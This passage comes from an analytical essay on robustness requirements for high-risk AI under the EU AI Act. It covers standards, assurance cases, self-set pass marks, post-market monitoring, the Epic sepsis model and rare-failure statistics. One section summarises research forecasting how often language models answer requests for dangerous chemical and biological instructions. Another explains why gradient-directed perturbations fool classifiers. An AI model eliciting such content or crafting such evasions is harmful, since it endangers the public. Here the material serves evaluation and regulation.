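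Part 3 covers only neural networks and, as an international draft, gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Before this draft, Tamponi and colleagues doubted that another part could give enough detail for every context. The draft largely supports their doubt, because it explains how to choose tests but leaves nearly all the choices open.

Catalogues of tests already exist. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* groups attack techniques by how much the tester has to know about the model. It lists Square Attack among those that require no knowledge. A standard could require providers to start from such a catalogue and explain any attacks they leave out.

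### Layered standards and a repository

The general and domain standards that Tamponi and colleagues propose would narrow the choice of tests further. The general standards would include minimum requirements for evidence, and the domain standards would give the causes of each disturbance and possible remedies. The researchers want the lists of disturbances to depend on the use, the data and the type of model. For example, text and images need different tests, as do face matching at a border and face matching in a photo album.

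The third layer is the shared repository. Each entry would link a test or remedy to the risks it addresses and state its limitations. Entries would also recommend benchmarks and regulatory sandboxes, controlled environments where companies can try out AI systems under an authority's supervision. Providers could report when a benchmark was no longer useful, and the standards organisations would learn which parts of a standard to revise.

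Tamponi and colleagues argue that domain standards would better satisfy the Commission's checklist, which calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. They criticise the Joint Research Centre's brief for expecting standards to apply across sectors and also be clear enough for each use, which they call "a hardly feasible ambition". Domain standards would leave less to the provider's judgement, but the provider would still choose its tests and thresholds from the options available.

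The repository also has a legal limitation, because only a cited standard gives a presumption of conformity, and adding a new attack to the repository doesn't change that standard. Making every new entry binding would mean assessing and citing it first, which would remove most of the repository's speed advantage. Tamponi and colleagues accept that providers' contributions would be "only informative" until an official update, so a provider could ignore a new attack until then.

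A process rule could solve part of this problem. The cited standard could require the provider to check the repository on a fixed date before each assessment and to give a reason for every relevant attack it did not run. The standard's wording would stay the same as the repository grew. The Commission might still object that it would be approving a list of attacks it had not seen.

Somebody also has to maintain the repository. Tamponi and colleagues describe a catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI from the OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, as a useful starting point but out of date. A more actively updated model may be the AI Exchange, an open catalogue of AI threats and controls run by OWASP, a non-profit group for software security. According to OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter*, its purpose is "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". By June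 2026 the exchange had more than 300 pages of free guidance, and OWASP (2026) described it as constantly evolving.

### Arguing that a system is robust

Even with good catalogues, a provider has to show that its tests support its conclusion. It can do this with an assurance case, a structured argument in which a main claim rests on smaller claims, each supported by evidence. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to Article 15(5).

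The first example is a system that translates computer code from one programming language to another. The main claim is that the system withstands attacks. Below that is a claim about every programming language it supports, and below that are claims about particular languages and tasks. The evidence includes tests of whether a translated program still does what the original did, and automated scans of the output for common security holes.

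The argument also includes objections to itself, called defeaters. In the coding example, one defeater is that an attacker might switch between contexts or construct complicated cases that the safeguards don't cover. The developer has to respond to each defeater by providing new evidence, changing the system or weakening the claim.

For the border matcher, the main claim might be that an applicant can't evade it by altering the visa photograph. A supporting claim would be that the matcher misses at most 5% of photographs altered within a set limit, and the evidence would be the results of an adaptive attack. An obvious defeater is that visa officers might overlook larger changes than the limit allows. The provider could address this by showing officers altered photographs and recording which alterations they notice. If the officers overlook much larger changes, the 5% figure no longer supports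 the main claim, and the provider has to test again.

A published attack that was unknown at the time of testing becomes a new defeater, a reason to doubt the assurance case. Momcilovic and colleagues expect some attacks to succeed, and think an assurance case's strength depends on how well the system deals with them. The Act requires appropriate resilience throughout the lifecycle, and this approach fits that requirement better than a single score from before sale does.

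The two cases are illustrations, though, and the paper doesn't test whether the method leads to more robust systems. A provider writing its own case can leave out the defeaters it finds hardest to answer. The structure makes it easier for an outsider to find weak points in the argument, but it doesn't ensure that an outsider reviews the case.

### When providers set their own pass marks

This leads to the main objection to regulating only the choice of tests. Providers of most systems in Annex III assess themselves, so the same company would choose the attacker, the tests and the pass mark, and then decide whether it had passed. Suppose two companies sell face matchers to border police and follow the same process standard, with these invented figures:

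| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | An applicant without a copy of the matcher | An applicant with a copy of the matcher |
| Allowed change | 2/255 per colour value | Any change that visa officers overlooked in a trial |
| Test | 500 photographs altered to fool a freely available network | Three weeks of adaptive attack by specialists, using 500 photographs |
| Pass mark | At most 5% missed | At most 30% missed |
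| Reason for the pass mark | The attack is easy to attempt, so few should succeed | Very few applicants could carry out such an attack |
| Result | 3% missed | 26% missed |

Both companies identified a threat, selected a matching test, set the pass mark in advance and recorded their reasons. If the standard requires only that, both comply. A buyer comparing the two results would prefer A's matcher, although B's specialists might be able to evade it almost every time. B spent more on testing and got a worse-looking result, so it has little reason to be as thorough next time.

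The objection is stronger for biometric systems, because providers that follow the harmonised standards can also choose internal control, which means assessing their own conformity without a notified body. A loose process standard could therefore let a provider set its own pass mark and avoid the notified body that would have questioned it.

Supporters can reply that A had to put its weakest assumption in writing. If A sells the same matcher to twenty border agencies, an official can ask why it thinks no applicant will obtain a copy or train a similar network. With a fixed battery, the committee makes such assumptions once for all providers, and no provider has to defend them for its own product. The committee also has to use judgement to set the pass mark.

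The reply depends on a competent outsider reading A's file. Under internal control, that may not happen until something goes wrong and somebody notices. An outsider who does read the file may not look very closely. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into concrete checks. Its only check for robustness to attacks is whether adversarial testing is conducted to uncover vulnerabilities. Both A and B would pass. The paper doesn't present its list as exhaustive, but a busy assessor could easily stop there.

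A better reply is to restrict what the provider may choose. The standard could require that testers have full access to the matcher and that a trial with visa officers set the limit on changes. It could also set a maximum share of misses for each type of use, and let providers depart from it only with an outside assessor's agreement. B's test would meet the first two requirements and A's would not, but B might have to improve its matcher to meet the third.

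To help buyers, the standard could require providers to report every result with its threat model. Article 13 of the Act already requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. A border agency would learn much more from "3% missed when applicants had no copy of the matcher" than from "3% missed", and it could ask A what happens when an applicant has a copy.

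## The case for monitoring systems in use

Whatever tests a provider chooses, it finishes them before the camera is used on travellers. Supporters of monitoring conclude that tests before sale can provide only part of the evidence, and that much of the rest has to come from the system's record in use.

The main legal argument for monitoring systems in use is that Article 15(1) covers a system's whole lifecycle. A face-matching system at a border might stay in service for ten years. In that time, cameras and attacks will change, the people in the stored photographs will get older, and officers may start to ignore alerts because so many are false. The system may therefore fail more often even though it has not changed.

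According to Recital 155 of the Act, providers should monitor their systems in use so that they can learn from experience and correct problems in time, especially if a system goes on learning after sale. EU car regulators followed similar reasoning when they added on-road emissions checks to the laboratory test.

Monitoring also covers the installed system and the people who use it, so a month of false alerts could reveal a badly set threshold.

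### From log entry to recall

The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the main steps in Articles 12, 26, 72, 20 and 73.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically in logs throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the systems work. For remote biometric identification, these logs must at least cover when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result.

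That minimum leaves out the input data when there is no match. If a matcher that records only what Article 12 requires misses the man with the altered photograph, it keeps no image of him. There is a good reason for the omission, since storing every traveller's face would seriously intrude on privacy, but it makes missed matches very hard to investigate.

Article 26 covers the deployer, which is whoever uses the system under its own authority. Here, the deployer is the border agency. The agency must monitor the matcher according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the agency has reason to think the matcher presents a risk, it must stop using the matcher and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

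Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance "actively and systematically", so that it can check whether the system still complies with the Act. The provider must do this under a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. As amended in July 2026, the article gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance on these plans, including a template. That deadline is three months before the rules apply to the border matcher.

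If the provider has reason to think that the matcher no longer complies, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct the matcher, disable it, withdraw it (stop further supply) or recall it (take it back or out of service). If the matcher presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents. These are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely causal link, and within these limits after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

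| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The provider must also investigate, but it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes, such as by retraining the matcher.

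Providers would not have to report many robustness failures. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as incidents or malfunctions, but providers have to report them only if they lead to one of the listed harms. For fundamental rights, the draft limits reporting to infringements that interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. A biometric system that often misidentifies people from particular ethnic groups would qualify. Wrongly detaining one traveller for an afternoon might not, and a single missed match would not unless it led to serious harm.

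### When an update needs a new assessment

A provider that finds a problem will usually want to change the system. If the change is a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment. Under the Act, a change is a substantial modification if it happens after sale, the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Changes in a system that keeps learning don't count if the provider determined them in advance and covered them in the first assessment.

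Many ordinary updates are hard to classify. Schnurr (2026) discusses several examples from hiring software in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. An employer might retrain the system on the last twelve months of applications, or use the vendor's own settings to lower the cut-off for its shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer version. Each of these updates could change who gets an interview, but whether it is a substantial modification depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on the subject.

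Schnurr also describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's vendor recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, so the update probably needs no new assessment. The second system may then perform worse, although nobody has changed it. Only someone monitoring the two systems together would notice, and Article 72 requires providers to analyse such interactions where relevant.

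The definition covers only changes to the system, which leaves a larger gap for robustness. If someone publishes a new attack on face matchers, the border matcher becomes easier to evade without being modified. The provider then needs no new assessment, but it may need one if it retrains the matcher to resist the attack. Article 20 still requires the provider to correct a matcher that no longer complies, but the prospect of a new assessment gives it a reason to decide that the matcher still does.

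The provider can reduce this problem by including future retraining, within stated limits, in its first assessment. Schnurr calls the breadth of that assessment a strategic choice. The Commission's general guide to product rules says that manufacturers needn't repeat tests on aspects a change doesn't affect. Some retesting is still sensible after a security fix, because adversarial training can make a matcher worse at recognising honest travellers.

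### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Performance in use can fall far short of a developer's figures, as it did with a model for predicting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Epic Systems, an American medical records software company, developed the model to score each patient's risk, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model did not need to pass review by the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and no formal system monitored its performance across hospitals, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

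Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the scores from Epic's model with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

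The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). About 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to check eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the group it could have helped most.

Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes and treated sepsis as starting when a doctor intervened. A model can do well under that definition by detecting that a doctor has already ordered tests or antibiotics.

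*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in 77,582 stays at the same hospitals. The AUROC was 0.87 when every prediction up to discharge was counted. It fell to 0.62 when only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted, and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when predictions made after doctors had begun to respond were also excluded.

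This is strong evidence against relying on a developer's own figures, but weaker evidence for monitoring in particular. The model did not necessarily get worse over time. Wong, Otles and colleagues used past records, so an independent tester with a better definition could have found much the same problem before any hospital started using the model.

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, before the study came out, and later adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. The new version reached customers in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it in live use across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, this time in line with Epic's figures.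 The old version, running silently in the background, did worse at every site.

The 2026 study is better evidence for monitoring than the 2021 one. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14, while another could use 37. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts, and it could not predict this from the developer's average figure. Even at these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. The results also exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

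Finding a problem doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. In August 2025, four years after the first study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model. Monitoring is also far from universal. A national survey cited in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* found that 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, most of them without continuous checks for drift, the gradual change in data or performance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release. The AI Act requires such a plan for high-risk systems.

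### How long it takes to notice

Even good monitoring takes time. Suppose that the border matcher's error rate doubles from 1% to 2%. The provider wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 1%. With p₀ as the old error rate and p₁ as the new one, it needs roughly this number of cases whose true answer is known:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

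The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.02, n is about 792. In 800 cases, the provider would expect 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at about 13. Because errors come in whole numbers, an exact calculation gives about 900 cases.

If staff can establish the true answer in 100 cases a week, 800 cases take eight weeks. If the matcher checks 10,000 travellers a week, the increase causes about 800 extra errors in that time. A sudden jump in the error rate from 1% to 5% takes only about a hundred cases, or one week, to detect.

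Detecting a change takes longer in smaller groups. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* warns that average figures can hide worsening performance for some patients, and they can do the same for some travellers. If one in ten of the checked cases involves a traveller over 70, the provider needs 80 weeks to detect the same doubling in that group. Missed matches are rarer still, because they can happen only to people who are in the database. If five such people cross each week, and staff somehow identify them all, collecting 800 cases takes about three years.

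The provider could look for smaller signs and raise the alarm sooner, but it would get more false alarms. Even with the 5% limit, six separate tests a year carry roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm.

### Missing answers and missing data

The eight-week estimate assumes that someone finds out the true answers. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that in many fields this feedback is late or incomplete. Engineers therefore watch for changes in the input data instead, although these correlate only weakly with loss of performance. New cameras might make every image slightly darker and set off an alarm without causing any errors. Ten altered visa photographs among a million would barely change the overall data, but could let ten people through.

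Researchers are trying to detect real deterioration in a model's performance without knowing the correct answers. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) argues that monitors should work on unlabelled data, and criticises earlier methods for raising false alarms when the data change but the model still works. A better monitor of this kind could help with dim light or ageing faces, but is less likely to help against an attacker who makes an input look ordinary.

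Sometimes a system changes the outcomes used to judge it. If a model warns of sepsis and a doctor prevents it with early treatment, the warning may look like a false alarm in the records. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) explains that such interventions distort the data used for monitoring. Hiring software has a similar problem, because an employer rarely learns how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

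The provider may not get the data. The deployer keeps the logs, and the duties to share information under Articles 26 and 72 don't cover "sensitive operational data" of law enforcement authorities. The Act defines this as data that relates to preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime and could jeopardise criminal proceedings if disclosed. A list of wanted people whom the matcher missed would be the most useful information the provider could have, but it could easily fall under that definition.

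Logs may also leave out what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible or from weak human oversight, and that records of inputs, outputs and errors don't capture these. For example, an officer who dismisses a correct alert after two seconds leaves much the same system log as one who studies it carefully.

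Attacks are the hardest case for monitoring. Article 15(5) calls for providers to detect and respond to attacks where appropriate. But a successful attack on the border matcher looks like normal use, because it produces "no match", the result for almost every traveller.

### Audits, staged release and continued attacks

Supporters of monitoring have practical replies to some of these problems. One is to check a random sample of cases instead of waiting for complaints. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that AI has cleared as normal, because people report too few problems with medical devices for incident reports to be sufficient.

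At the border, officers could take fingerprints from a random sample of travellers and compare them with those in the visa records. If the fingerprints match a record and the face matcher found nothing, the matcher has missed a match. This would reveal common failures, such as poor performance on older faces, but it would be a very slow way to find attackers. If one traveller in 100,000 uses an altered photograph, an audit of 100 people a week would find one about every 19 years.

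Staged release can limit the harm that occurs before a problem is detected. Schnurr describes how software companies give a new version to a few selected customers, or route a random share of users to it and compare the results. The Act's research exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so such trials of high-risk systems are still subject to the Act. Article 60 allows them under set conditions.

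A border agency could start with one crossing, or run the new matcher silently while officers continue to act on the old one. But a smaller trial produces less evidence. If the single crossing gives ten confirmed answers a week, collecting the 800 cases would take 80 weeks, so a short trial would reveal only large failures.

The most useful reply for Article 15(5) is to keep attacking the system after sale. Testers could add altered photographs of volunteers to a separate test database and then have the volunteers walk past the camera. They would know the true answers because they made the photographs, so they could collect 800 cases in days. They could repeat the test whenever the agency changes its cameras or somebody publishes a new attack. The "Life cycle triggers" heading in prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard, suggests that JTC 21 has considered when providers should test again.

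## What a passed test says about inputs that were not tested

Supporters of all four approaches would test the border matcher before sale. They disagree about how much a pass shows, because a test covers a few thousand photographs and the matcher will process millions of others. What a pass shows about those others depends on whether they turn up by chance or someone picks them to make the matcher fail.

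### The rule of three

For ordinary travellers, statistics gives a fairly simple answer. Suppose the matcher fails on a share p of all the cases it will meet, and a tester draws n of those cases at random. The chance that the matcher gets all n right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a run without failures would be very lucky. To find the highest believable p, the tester looks for the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

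(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

With 1,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.3%, so a matcher that passed all 1,000 could still fail up to 3,000 times in a million decisions. If the buyer wants no more than one failure in 100,000, the provider needs about 300,000 tests with no failures. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the provider would need about 474,000 tests.

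The limit is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be far lower. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make such effects look more common than they are. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction, the limit is one in 1,000, even if the true rate is one in a million.

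The rule also has a history in biometrics. In 2017, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for passwordless login, split the "Rule of 3" section of its draft requirements into one section for false accepts and another for false rejects, according to the revision history in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

A system can fail some tests and still pass most batteries, and random sampling gives a good estimate of how often common failures occur. If a matcher gets 4,750 of 5,000 randomly drawn pairs right, its measured failure rate is 5%, and the 95% upper confidence limit on its true failure rate is about 5.5%.

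### What the rule assumes

All of this depends on the tester drawing cases the way real use will produce them. A committee that writes a fixed battery usually has other aims, such as including every kind of blur. If it takes its 5,000 photographs in a studio, the limit applies to studio photographs and may not hold for photographs taken at a border crossing at night.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the same point about software in general. They argue that a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment, and that engineers had no way to predict it from tests in a different one.

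The tests must also be independent. If the matcher's mistakes depend mostly on who is in the photographs, a thousand pairs of photographs of 50 people are closer to 50 tests than to 1,000. Somebody also has to notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

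The rule also applies to subgroups, but n is then the number of tests in the subgroup. If only 100 of the 1,000 clean tests involved travellers over 70, the limit for that group is 3%, ten times the overall figure.

The result applies only to the version the provider tested. Retraining the matcher might fix one weakness and introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini regard this as a serious problem for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the new version for a long time without a failure. A provider that retrains every year would need another 300,000 clean tests each time to keep making the same claim.

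### Failures too rare to test for

Some industries need failure rates far below one in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a common requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft just meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They ask what an observer with no earlier opinion about a program should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Their answer for the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is:

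t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. For a 50% chance of running a billion hours without a failure, it needs a billion failure-free hours of testing, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

An observer could start with a more favourable opinion, for example because the developer's earlier products worked well. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence helps, but not enough. In one of their examples, the buyer wants a typical time to failure of a million hours and will test for only 1,000. To be confident of the million hours after the test, the buyer has to be almost confident of it before the test begins.

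Kalra and Paddock did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the exact version of the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

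That is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, and the developer wanted an 80% chance of proving them safer at the same level of confidence, the fleet would have to drive over 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Testing for more frequent events takes much less driving. A fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries with 3.9 million injury-free miles, which the same hundred cars could drive in two months.

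Ten years later, the American robotaxi company Waymo has nearly reached the lower figure, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo still does not report a separate result for deaths, because it considers the distance too short for a statistically significant one. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, it reports a 95% reduction, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. These miles come from many software releases, so they are better evidence about Waymo's cars over the years than about the latest version.

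The border matcher's targets are less demanding, but its missed matches are as hard to test as rare crashes. If five people in the database cross each week, collecting 300,000 cases at the border would take more than 1,100 years. The provider would have to test in a laboratory, with two photographs of each of 300,000 people, and then argue that these photographs resemble the ones taken at the border.

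IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest safety level. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### Forecasts from near misses

The rule of three uses very little of the information in a test, because it counts only passes and failures. A provider can learn more by measuring how close each pass came to failure.

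*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. A language model's replies vary by chance, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once may answer it the next time. The researchers define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A model can pass a test that samples one reply to a query even if that query's elicitation probability is one in 1,000.

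The method then estimates how the elicitation probability of the worst query rises with the number of queries. It fits a line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test, after a change of scale that makes the relationship roughly straight. Extending the line predicts the elicitation probability of the worst query in a much larger set. If q(n) is the highest elicitation probability expected among n queries, the line implies that −ln q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

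For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability q of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1%. Then −ln q has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 3.1 for 10,000 queries and 2.0 for 100,000. The worst query in 10,000 should therefore succeed about 5% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 13% of the time, although no query in the test of 1,000 exceeded 1%.

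The method was tested on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries generated for each. When it used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

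A factor of ten is a wide margin for a legal pass mark, but a rough forecast that the worst query will succeed about half the time is still more useful than the rule of three. After 900 clean queries, the rule of three shows only that the failure rate is at most 0.33%, which allows anywhere from 0 to 300 failures in the next 90,000.

Something similar might work for the border matcher. A provider could record the distance between the templates in every genuine pair and see how fast the largest distance approaches the threshold t as the test grows. The provider would first have to check that the largest distances follow a regular pattern.

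But Jones and colleagues assume, as the rule of three does, that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. Their simulated attackers don't adapt to the model's replies, though the researchers accept that real attackers may. They also studied deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. They suggest continuing the forecasts with queries from actual use, which would help more if the users changed gradually than if a new attack were published overnight.

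### Why a chosen change is different

A very simple matcher shows how much difference an attacker makes. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 numbers from a photograph by +1 or −1, adds up the results, and reports a match if the total is above a threshold. Somebody may raise or lower each number by ε, an amount too small for a person to notice.

If coin flips decide the direction of each change, most of the effects cancel out. The typical shift in the total, measured by its standard deviation, is √10,000 × ε, or 100ε. An attacker who knows the weights can lower every number with a weight of +1 and raise every number with a weight of −1, so that all 10,000 effects add up and the total falls by 10,000ε. Each number changes by the same amount in both cases, but the attacker's shift is about 100 times as large as the typical random one.

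When all inputs have equal weight, the ratio is the square root of the number of inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, has 150,528 colour values, so the ratio would be about 388. The ratio is smaller if only a few inputs matter. A matcher that gave equal weight to 100 of its 10,000 numbers and ignored the rest would have a ratio of 10.

Now suppose the man's unaltered photograph scores 1,000ε above the threshold. A random change would have to shift the total by ten standard deviations to hide him, which has a chance of less than one in 10²¹. A tester could try a million random changes, see no failures, and conclude by the rule of three that at most three in a million random changes would break the match. That conclusion is correct, but an attacker who chooses the right direction for slightly more than 55% of the numbers breaks the match every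 time, even if the rest are changed in the wrong direction.

That 55% may help explain why Carlini and Wagner could fool a digit detector with attacks they developed on their own copy. In the simple matcher, a copy that shows the right direction to change six numbers in ten is enough to fool it. An attacker who has no copy but can see the score could learn every direction in about 10,000 attempts by changing one number at a time.

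Real face matchers are not simple sums, but for very small changes to the input, a neural network often behaves roughly like one, with the gradient as its weights. This is why attacks that follow the gradient so often succeed where random noise of the same size does nothing.

Testers cannot apply the rule of three to attacks before sale, because nobody has a sample of the photographs that attackers will submit. Such a sample would also go out of date as attackers responded to each fix.

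If a beam holds ten tonnes, it will hold five, so a mechanical engineer can cover every smaller load with one test. This reasoning doesn't carry over well to software, which, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, lacks this kind of continuity. Software failures come from "specific, non-obvious combinations of events" rather than from too much of some measurable stress. A matcher that withstands heavy random noise may fail on a much fainter pattern that somebody chose deliberately.

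### Whether anyone can measure coverage

If a standard required providers to show that their tests cover a sufficient share of possible attacks, providers could not calculate that share, because nobody has a complete list of possible attacks.

A measure of coverage could count possible changes to an input instead of attack methods. RobustBench's limit for CIFAR-10 allows up to 17 settings for each of a picture's 3,072 colour values, which makes about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible versions of one small picture. A billion tests would cover a negligible share of them, and as the simple matcher shows, the dangerous versions may be extremely rare.

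A more realistic measure is the share of relevant attack techniques tested from a catalogue, such as ETSI's or OWASP's. If a provider has tested 18 of 20, an assessor can ask about the other two, which helps to find careless omissions. But testing 90% of the techniques in a catalogue does not mean testing 90% of all possible attacks, and the figure could drop when the catalogue grows.

Ecologists estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have seen. Testers could use one of their methods to estimate how many weaknesses have been missed, by having two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses in the matcher, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, so it presumably found about half of all weaknesses, which means there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so about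 five remain.

The method assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find. If both teams have read the same papers and use the same software, they will tend to find the same easy weaknesses, so their lists overlap more and the estimate of what remains is too low. Littlewood and Strigini describe a related effect in experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than expected by chance, partly because some inputs were difficult for all of them.

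They also give a formula for estimating the chance of another success, which assumes that the next case is drawn from the same collection as the earlier ones. If a development method has worked in all n past projects, an observer with no earlier opinion should put the chance of success in the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a matcher that has withstood ten types of attack, this gives 11/12, or about 92%, for an eleventh. But an attacker who knows the first ten failed will try something different, so the eleventh attack is not another draw from the same collection.

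A search for weaknesses tends to find the least obvious ones last, so even a long search can miss them. Littlewood and Strigini show this with records from a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. An attacker who found such a fault could trigger it every day, even though hardly anyone would meet it in ordinary use.

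Coverage figures can show that a provider has neglected something known, but they cannot set an upper limit on how often unknown attacks succeed. To set that limit, the provider has to rule out successful attacks for every input change of a certain kind at once.

### Proof by adding noise

For some systems, mathematics can do this. One part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers such formal methods, and one of the best-known techniques for large image networks is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Applied to a photograph that a matcher compares with a live image, it works like this:

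1. Make many copies of the photograph and add random noise to each colour value. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.
2. Run the network on every noisy copy and count the answers.
3. Report the most common answer as the system's answer.
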